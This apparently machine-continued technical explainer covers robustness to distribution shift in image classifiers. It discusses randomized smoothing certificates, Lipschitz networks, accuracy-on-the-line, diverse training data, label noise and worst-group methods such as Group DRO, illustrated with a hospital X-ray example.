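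Another approach is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before an ordinary classifier sees it. The proof still applies because the cleaner and the classifier together count as f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image equals

x + s × (actual noise − estimated noise)

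so any error in the estimate leaves a residue. On 3,000 small photographs, the distance between the original and the cleaned copy grew steadily with s. The classifier therefore meets a covariate shift that the defence itself has created. Their remedy is to search for the noise that, after cleaning, confuses the classifier most, and to train on the result. They report higher certified accuracy on three benchmarks, including ImageNet.

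The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. Two of the smoothing results come from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The figures for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise, come from Lin and colleagues. The last row is LipNeXt, a deterministic alternative to smoothing (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Method | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Noisy copies per image |
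|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | – | 49 | 37 | 100,000 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2026 test | 56.1 | 47.6 | – | 2,000 |
| Diffusion cleaning + vision transformer | – | 51.6 | – | 10,000 |
| UCAN | – | 58.9 | 50.1 | 100,000 |
| LipNeXt | 41.2 | – | 22.4 | none |

Lin and colleagues report 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at 1.0 for their method, LBS, which takes 10.8 seconds per image against 123.5 for standard smoothing. LBS approximates the network near the image by a linear function and calculates how noise would spread through that function, rather than running the network on noisy copies. Its confidence level accounts for sampling from the approximation but not for the difference between the approximation and the network, which seems large. On CIFAR-10, standard smoothing of a network trained without noise was right on 8.4% of images, no better than guessing among the ten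 classes, while the reported figure for LBS on a network trained without noise is 85.4%. A faithful approximation should have given similarly low accuracy, so the LBS figures are better read as estimates than as proofs.

LipNeXt certifies answers without noise by using the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast a model's output can change. Moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. If a two-class model gives a positive score for "pneumonia" and a negative one for "healthy", a score of 0.8 with K = 1 cannot change sign within a distance of 0.8. For a deep network, developers multiply the constants of the layers, and the product can be too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, which reduces the guaranteed distance for the same score to about 0.0008.

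Hu and colleagues keep K at 1 by building their network, LipNeXt, from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect data without changing its length. Adjusting these matrices directly during training let them scale up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. The LipNeXt model for radius 1.0 correctly classifies 41.0% of unaltered photographs, and the one for radius 0.14 correctly classifies 57.0%. LipNeXt certifies fewer images than smoothing at both radii, but it needs only one run of the network and its guarantee has no failure rate.

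Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's failure rate of up to 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. The second objection is weak, because when 100,000 copies all get the same answer, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8 to 3.6 times the noise's standard deviation.

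### The cost of each certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds to get an answer without a radius from 100 noisy copies, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images. The classifier can also process the copies in parallel on many processors.

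The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are enough, with little loss. The formula supports this for moderate radii. If 90% of the copies vote for A and s = 0.5, the radius is about 0.63 with 100,000 copies and about 0.56 with 1,000. The loss is greater for large radii, because the largest certifiable radius falls from 1.9 to 1.2.

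Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. Because these predictions can be too high, they are compared with real votes on held-out images to set a safety margin, which is subtracted from every later prediction. If the network predicts 0.95 and the margin is 0.04, the radius at s = 0.5 is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.91) = 0.67. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. Because of the extra training, the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

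Zargarbashi and colleagues propose another shortcut, ProxC, which approves an answer if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then choose the lowest threshold at which ProxC rarely approves images that fail the certificate, with an allowance for tampering. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, ProxC approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. It ran the network 50 times to choose the answer and once to check it, compared with 2,000 runs for the full certificate. At radius 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of images and the full certificate 55%. At radius 0.75, ProxC approved none. Developers can also run the full certificate on the images that ProxC rejects. At radius 0.14, this raised approvals to 72% but took 829 runs per image.

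Both shortcuts give a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over many images, whereas ordinary smoothing gives 99.9% confidence for each image. ProxC limits false approvals, meaning approved answers that tampering has changed, to an average of 5% of all images. The measured rate at radius 0.14 was 2.3%. But if ProxC approves 56% of images, the guarantee allows almost one approval in eleven to be false. The errors can also cluster, so all 50 false approvals permitted among 1,000 X-rays could fall on the 60 patients X-rayed in bed. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, and suggest uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets.

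### Larger images

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input, no matter how many samples are used. The formula for R does not contain d, but the total length of the noise is about s√d. If an image can tolerate only a fixed total amount of noise, s must shrink as d grows, and R shrinks with it.

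Cohen and colleagues had answered in 2019 that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. The same scene at 224 by 224 pixels has 16 pixels for every one at 56 by 56. Averaging each block of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so s and R can both be four times as large. This argument is fair for photographs, where neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but the protection per pixel is no stronger. A radius of 0.16 on the small colour image and 0.64 on the large one both allow an average change of about 0.42 grey levels per value. The argument is also weaker for an X-ray in which the sign of disease is a line a pixel or two wide, because averaging would blur it.

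Xia and colleagues split each image into two half-images with alternating pixels, smooth each half separately and add up the votes. If both halves give the same pA, the certified radius is √2 times larger, so 0.64 becomes 0.91. On ImageNet, with noise-trained networks, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 48.4% to 52.0%. At radius 2.0 it rose from 0% to 21%, but the baseline is zero only because they used noise of at most s = 0.5 for standard smoothing, which caps its radius at 1.9. The radius improves only by a constant factor, so the limit still tightens as images grow.

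### Whether certification provides security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position*, a June 2025 position paper, that certificates may provide "security theater" instead of security. They point out that the radius measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, whether or not the current answer is right, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with 75% of the votes. With s = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34, although the classifier is useless.

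Certificates can even help an attacker, because anyone who can see the radius knows to search only outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

A certificate based on length covers few changes that touch every pixel. Altering every value by one grey level, which nobody would see, is a change of length 1.5, outside the radius of 0.64. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes many values by large amounts. Smoothing an image also does not protect against changes to other inputs. Seferis and colleagues apply it to chat models that accept pictures, by adding noise to the picture and having a second model judge whether each reply is harmful. A certificate then shows that no small change to the picture can turn a majority of refusals into harmful replies, but an attacker can still reword the text.

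Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other safeguards. They also consider the objection that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who understand the limits, and answer that the people who buy and use these systems often are not specialists.

They also concede that if an attacker can change an image only by less than the radius, the answer is the same as for the original, which limits their argument. Hospital B would not know whether someone had tampered with an X-ray, but it would know that tampering of that size had not changed the answer. The certificate's value therefore depends on whether something outside the model keeps attackers within the limit. It offers no protection against someone who can edit the file, because that person can make any change. Even an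 attacker who stays within the radius can push the votes close to a tie and make the smoothed classifier abstain, a weakness Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. If abstentions go to a radiologist, the attacker can still cause a lot of extra work.

### Wrong answers and new hospitals

A certified answer can be wrong. Suppose a patient at hospital B has edema and 95% of the noisy copies vote "no edema". With s = 0.5, the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.82, larger than in the correct example above. Certified accuracy does count right answers, but only on labelled test images. A hospital has no labels yet for today's X-rays, and certified accuracy measured on ImageNet or at hospital A does not carry over to them. After smoothing, the network that caught one of 121 edema cases at Stanford could miss the other 120 and still certify each wrong answer.

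The radius is also too small to cover a change of scanner. If hospital B's machine makes every value in a 224 by 224 colour image paler by 5% of the scale, the change has a length of about 19, some 30 times the radius of 0.64. The noise levels in these experiments cannot certify a radius that large. Even at s = 1, the largest possible radius with 100,000 copies is 3.8.

Ordinary smoothing certificates remain valid at hospital B because the proof assumes nothing about where an image comes from. The certificates that take less compute lose this guarantee, because Park and colleagues' margin and ProxC's threshold both depend on held-out images from the same source as the future ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest resetting the threshold on a few recent images after a shift. This is easy for a hospital to do because it needs no labels, but without labels it cannot show whether the model's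 answers there are correct.

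## Making the training data more diverse

Developers can collect different images instead of adding noise to those they already have. Suppose the developers at hospital A have trained a classifier on 50,000 X-rays and can afford to label another 50,000. Taking them from hospital A's own archive gives more data from the same source. Taking 5,000 from each of ten other hospitals gives more varied data. Taking them all from hospital B, where the developers plan to use the classifier, gives data that match the place of use.

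Studies often credit "diverse data" with a gain that could come from any of these. The difference matters for assurance because if a model does well at hospital B only after training on images from hospital B, its score there is weak evidence of how well it will do at hospital C.

### Accuracy on the line

A model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 means that every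 point lies on the line. For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, the R² was 0.984.

The line is straight only if both accuracies first go through Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function from the certified radius. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where z is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, then z changes by the same factor for every classifier:

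Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

With α/γ = 0.7, models that score 80%, 90% and 95% at hospital A score 72%, 82% and 88% at hospital B. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but with thousands of input values this hardly moves them relative to any particular boundary. The argument therefore assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the model learned, which is false when the model relies on a spurious correlation that the shift changes.

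Effective robustness is a model's distance above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the baseline: the shifted accuracy that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts from acc₁. In the example above, β(80%) is 72%. A model that scores 80% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B has an effective robustness of +6 points. One that scores 90% and 82% has none.

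Hospital B should still buy the second model, because 82% is better than 78%. Effective robustness measures whether a training method did something that ordinary improvement would not have done, so it can't show on its own which model is best. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to the same network. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and, for one common design, an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They did better on the changed frames than the line predicts from their standard accuracy, but networks of that design were still more accurate on those frames without the special training.

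### What the ImageNet and CLIP studies found

More data of the same kind raises a model's accuracy on shifted data only as much as expected from the linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, up to 80% of it, and larger subsets gave higher accuracy on both test sets, along the same line. Taori and colleagues found the same when they cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, and when they cut the number of classes.

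Their main study compared 204 ImageNet models, 30 of them trained on far more data than the rest. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 300 million Google images, about 300 times the usual amount, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Another network trained on the same images scored +1.1, networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored +1.5, and one trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 scored +2.1. Training on more data was the only type of method that improved results on several natural shifts, but even with these gains, most of the gap remained. Low error on artificially corrupted images, which noise injection aims for, was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

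In 2021, CLIP achieved a much larger gain. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million web images with their captions, and it can classify a picture without further training by checking which class name fits it best. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so the cause of the gain was unclear.

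Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether CLIP's robustness came from learning from language or from its training images. They built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary class labels, using the same pictures. Both models showed nearly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets, so learning from language had not made the difference. In a second test they used 15 million captioned Flickr photos. A network that learned from the pictures alone, and then from simple labels for about a tenth of them, reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted sets. CLIP training on the same collection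 reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the mix of images it had trained on.

More data is still useful, since moving up the line is also progress. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) trained a small model that reads text in images on sets of 1 million to 5 million samples, drawn from a deliberately varied pool, and accuracy rose from 67.1% to 78.4% as the sets grew. The paper credits the variety for the steady gain, but it did not run the same test with narrow data, so it cannot show how much smaller the gain would have been.

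### Variety or a match

Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the mix helped. Several standard robustness tests consist of drawings, paintings and cartoons, and CLIP's web images include many such images. CLIP might have learned to cope with unfamiliar styles, or it might simply have seen the tested styles during training.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported a first check, in which CLIP lost little accuracy when retrained without the images most similar to the test images, suggesting real generalisation. But removing near-copies of particular drawings leaves other drawings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" (sketches, paintings and similar images) and found at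 least 11 million renditions still in the pruned dataset.

They also used the classifier to assemble training sets with and without renditions, and trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images. All three models scored about 37% on photographs. On renditions, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0%, while the model trained on a random sample of the web scored 40.7%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.5%. After they removed mislabelled images from the test sets, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% on renditions, less than half the random-sample model's 39.6%. The ratio between the two models' scores stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million, so there is little reason to think that more photographs would have closed the gap.

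Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore came from training data that resembled the test data, though variety also helps somewhat. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size but different content, and tested them all on sketches of the same objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
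|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects that were possible answers in the test | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the test objects themselves | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, although the model had seen no sketches from that collection. Matching data raised it by another 14 points. The benefit also depended on which style was held back. When it was quick doodles, no mixture of the other styles taught the model to recognise them.

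The 28.1% is the most useful figure for a hospital. Training on sketches of only some of the possible answers made the model slightly worse than training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched, and the higher score with sketches of unrelated objects supports their explanation. If hospital B sent hospital A only X-rays of pneumonia patients, the classifier could learn that any image from hospital B's scanner means pneumonia.

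More varied training data is also more likely to help when it varies in the same ways as the data the model will meet in use. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet departed from the usual linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data when tested on wildlife photos from new cameras, but followed it on satellite images. They suggest this is because ImageNet includes many camera angles, which helps with badly placed wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on artificial datasets with controlled shifts, but their advantage was often limited on real-world datasets.

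### Variety in robot data

Robotics allows a cleaner test because researchers can choose how many places to visit and how much to record in each. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a team led by Tsinghua University recorded more than 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water from a bottle. The team trained robots to imitate these demonstrations, then tested the robots in unfamiliar rooms, often with unfamiliar objects.

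Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of a room and an object, whether the training data had 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Adding more rooms and objects kept improving performance. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations for each, robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks, in eight rooms that were not in the training data.

The shortfall from a perfect score shrank as a power of the number of room-object pairs. For one task, placing a computer mouse on its pad, the score with 32 pairs was 0.93 out of 1, and the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. This implies that quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the shortfall, so each further improvement takes more pairs than the last. Performance also varied between rooms. Success at pouring water averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the eight rooms, so the robot could perform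 much worse than average in some users' rooms.

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving models, shows that more varied training data can raise accuracy in some conditions and lower it in others. Training on two sets of driving conditions instead of one raised a model's accuracy in an unfamiliar city setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the original conditions from 100% to 98.3%. With a third set, accuracy in one other unfamiliar condition fell from 99.4% to 94.1%.

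### Variety that teaches a shortcut

Pooling many narrow datasets produces a large collection that seems diverse, but a model can learn shortcuts from the differences between the datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory filmed a few tasks from its own camera positions, so a robot could learn to guess the task from the camera angle and ignore its instructions.

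They calculate how much one factor reveals about another, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large datasets that share no camera positions and no tasks, the answer is

4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety inside the datasets, measured in bits. A factor with n equally likely values counts as log₂ n bits, and C is the sum over both factors and both datasets. If each laboratory has one camera position and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, meaning the task can be predicted exactly from the camera position. If each has four positions and four tasks, combined in every way, C is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the result is 1/3. The result falls to 0 if both laboratories use the same positions and the same tasks in the same proportions.

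The formula assumes that tasks and camera positions are independent within each laboratory. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of positions from 2 to 10 but tied each task to its own position, a simulated robot's success rate on unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero.

They also fine-tuned a robot arm on two instructions, one filmed from camera A and the other from camera B. When given the second instruction in a scene seen through camera A, the arm tended to carry out the first. It succeeded on such swapped combinations only 20% of the time. The researchers then added recordings of a third object, filmed from both cameras, and success rose to 75%, although the new recordings did not include the swapped combinations. They were only evidence that the camera angle does not determine the task. This was a small experiment with one arm, but the idea also applies to X-rays. When Mai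 and Hall took COVID-19 images and pneumonia images from unrelated hospitals, noise injection did not stop their networks from using the hospital as a clue. Adding images of another disease, taken at both hospitals, might have helped more.

### Domain randomization

Varied real-world data is expensive to collect, so robot developers also generate it in simulation. Domain randomization means training a model in a simulator that randomly changes its physics, such as friction, weight and motor delay, and its appearance, such as textures, lighting and camera position. Because the changes are random, they carry no information about the right action, and the model has to rely on what stays constant. Developers hope that the real world then falls within the range of the simulated ones. If a simulated cube weighs anything from 50 to 150 grams during training, a real cube of 90 grams should cause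 no problems, but one of 300 grams still might.

In an early demonstration in 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2025, Xing and colleagues applied a related idea to recorded data, using an image generator to redraw each recording from the other camera's position instead of filming a third object. Success on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 55%, a smaller gain than with real recordings.

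Developers can randomise only the variations they think of and can simulate. Hospital A could easily randomise the brightness and contrast of its X-rays. Turning an X-ray of a standing patient into a convincing bedside image is much harder, because at the bedside the heart looks larger and the lungs fill differently.

### Training on several hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS is a public collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The task is to predict whether a small patch contains tumour. Models are trained on slides from some of the hospitals and tested on slides from another hospital.

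Miller and colleagues trained many types of network on this dataset and found no linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the unseen hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to about 95% at the unseen one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the training hospitals a better predictor. The experiment did not include models trained at a single hospital, so it cannot show how much the extra hospitals helped. It does show that a model can train on several hospitals, score 95% on all of them, and still do no better than guessing at the next one. The animal-identification network described earlier failed in a similar way.

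A developer could not have picked the good models by their scores at the training hospitals, and in some cases would have picked the wrong ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks trained on the same slides and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. They found similar reversals on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these reversals because researchers pooled models with different starting points and tested each only at the end of its training. A developer can instead keep one hospital's data out of training and choose between models by their results there, but this is only reliable to the extent that the held-out hospital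 resembles the next one where the model is used.

### Diluted sources and wrong labels

Adding data from another source can also reduce the robustness a model gains from a good one. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of web images. No collection was best everywhere. Pictures from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on household objects in odd positions. Models trained on an equal mixture of two other collections, 15 million images in total, fell on a line between the lines for the two collections alone. Using all 30 million images from both gave the same line. The larger set can still raise accuracy by moving the model along that line, but it does not restore the robustness of the better source. Suppose hospital C's images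 alone would put a model 6 points above the baseline at hospital B, and hospital D's would put it on the baseline. Pooling them equally might then put the model about 3 points above the baseline.

How much to dilute the original training data with other kinds of data depends on what the developer needs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced almost a quarter of their training photographs with renditions and measured no loss of performance on photographs. For a hospital that already knows where it will use a model, adding a modest share of images from that place seems better than adding a large general pool.

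Wrong labels can do more damage, because they can reverse the slope of the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, and made some labels wrong at random. They trained networks to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and tested them on correctly labelled images where colour was a weaker clue. Networks that did better on familiar data also did better under the shift when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were.

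They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, with the region of the world as the misleading clue and a 50% chance that each label was corrupted. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data again moved in opposite directions when the networks had memorised the wrong labels. When training stopped before that point, or when the labels were clean, the two rose together.

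Suppose a linear model gives a pneumonia patient a score of +2 from real signs of disease, and any positive score means "pneumonia". To fit mislabelled training images, the model has also put a weight of 0.1 on each of many irrelevant details, such as background texture. At hospital A, the effects of these details average out. At hospital B, each detail differs by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, so each subtracts 0.05. The score is still +1 with 20 such details, but with 100 it falls to −3 and the model misses the pneumonia.

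Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. The chance of an error under shift grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses and with the smallest weight it puts on them. The proof assumes that the shift moves those features, on balance, against their weights. If the details at hospital B differed in random directions, most of the changes would cancel, and the straight line describes that case.

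More data does not solve this problem. If 2% of labels are wrong, 10,000 images contain 200 errors to memorise and 100,000 contain 2,000. In simulations with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it under shift when some labels were wrong. Half the labels in the satellite experiment were open to corruption, far more than a careful hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect there cannot be assumed for ordinary medical data. But large medical collections, such as the NIH chest X-rays, often take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a developer who combines several collections also combines their errors. Two inexpensive precautions are to stop training before the network fits every example and to have radiologists check a sample of labels from each new source.

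## Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Suppose hospital A tests its classifier on 1,000 patients. The classifier is right about 98% of the 950 common cases and 40% of the 50 rare ones. That makes 931 + 20 = 951 correct answers, an average accuracy of 95.1%. If it were wrong about every rare case, the average would still be 93.1%. At a hospital with equal numbers of common and rare cases, the same classifier would have an average accuracy of 69%.

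*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports real examples of this pattern. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The bird matches the background in 95% of the training images. One classifier was right about 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments. The lowest accuracy for any group was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so the classifier called more than half of them toxic.

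Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group of cases:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

Hospital A's classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 40%. Researchers usually define a group by the right answer together with a feature that a model might use as a shortcut. Waterbirds therefore has four groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, count 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. For hospital A's X-rays, the groups would be defined by whether the patient has pneumonia or is healthy, and whether the X-ray was taken in bed or in the department.

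Standard training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts according to its share of the data. The alternative is to minimise the largest group loss:

standard training: minimise α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …

worst-group training: minimise max(L₁, L₂, …)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g and α_g is the group's share of cases. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.05 on common cases and 1.5 on rare ones, while model Q has 0.15 and 0.4. If 5% of cases are rare, the average loss is 0.12 for P and 0.16 for Q, so standard training favours P. The largest group loss is 1.5 for P and 0.4 for Q, so worst-group training favours Q.

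Worst-group accuracy matters for assurance because it sets a lower bound on average accuracy. If hospital B has the same groups of patients in different proportions, average accuracy there cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. Unlike a certified radius, this bound comes from measurement, and it depends on the patients within each group resembling those in the test.

### How Group DRO changes the weights

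Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the largest group loss. Always training on the worst group alone would be unstable, so the algorithm gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Start with equal weights that add up to 1.
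2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and calculate the network's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 on the common group and 1.3 on the rare one. After one draw from each, the weights before rescaling are 0.5 × e^0.05 = 0.53 and 0.5 × e^0.65 = 0.96. Rescaling gives 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stay the same, another round gives 0.23 and 0.77. The rare group's weight keeps growing until the network improves on that group.

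The algorithm alone does little for a large network, which can memorise the whole training set and bring the training loss close to zero on every group, including the worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that such networks did poorly on rare groups because they failed to generalise to new examples, so they also used a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early. With these changes, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

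They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 3, this adds 0.05 for landbirds on land and 0.40 for waterbirds on land. The extra term makes the algorithm give more weight to small groups, on which networks usually generalise worst.

### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

Reweighting is a simpler method in which developers fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, point out that a large network may still reach the same solution as it would without reweighting. Once it has memorised an image and the loss is zero, multiplying the loss by 62 still gives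 zero. Reweighting therefore needs a regularisation penalty or early stopping to have much effect.

In last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, developers first train a network in the standard way. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. This works if the network has already learned the useful features and the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight.

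The linear model from the discussion of noise injection shows why a balanced set helps. The weights (4, 0), which use only the lung shadow, and (2, 2), which also use the bedside view, fitted hospital A's data equally well. A balanced set also contains healthy patients X-rayed in bed and pneumonia patients X-rayed in the department. The weights (2, 2) give both groups a score of 2, but the correct scores are 0 and 4, so only (4, 0) fits all four groups.

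The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds validation set, the held-out images that developers use to choose settings, has 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced set of its four groups can contain at most 4 × 133 = 532 images. The training set has fewer than half as many waterbirds on land. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that, of the four standard benchmarks, only Waterbirds has a different mix of groups in its held-out data than in its training data. Results on Waterbirds may therefore overstate how well a method works if it learns from held-out images.

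### Results on four benchmarks

The other two benchmarks are CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue to contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, from the comparison by Qiao and colleagues.

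| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Reweighting | training and validation | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GSR | validation | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |
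| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SELF | none | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | – |

GSR, Qiao and colleagues' own method, uses the labelled validation examples to weight a set of unlabelled examples, then retrains the last layer on the weighted set. When they assigned the wrong class to up to 40% of the unlabelled examples, worst-group accuracy hardly fell, because the method gave almost no weight to mislabelled examples from rare groups. JTT trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples on which the first had high loss. SELF retrains the last layer on examples that the model and an auxiliary model disagree about, which tend to include more of the rare groups.

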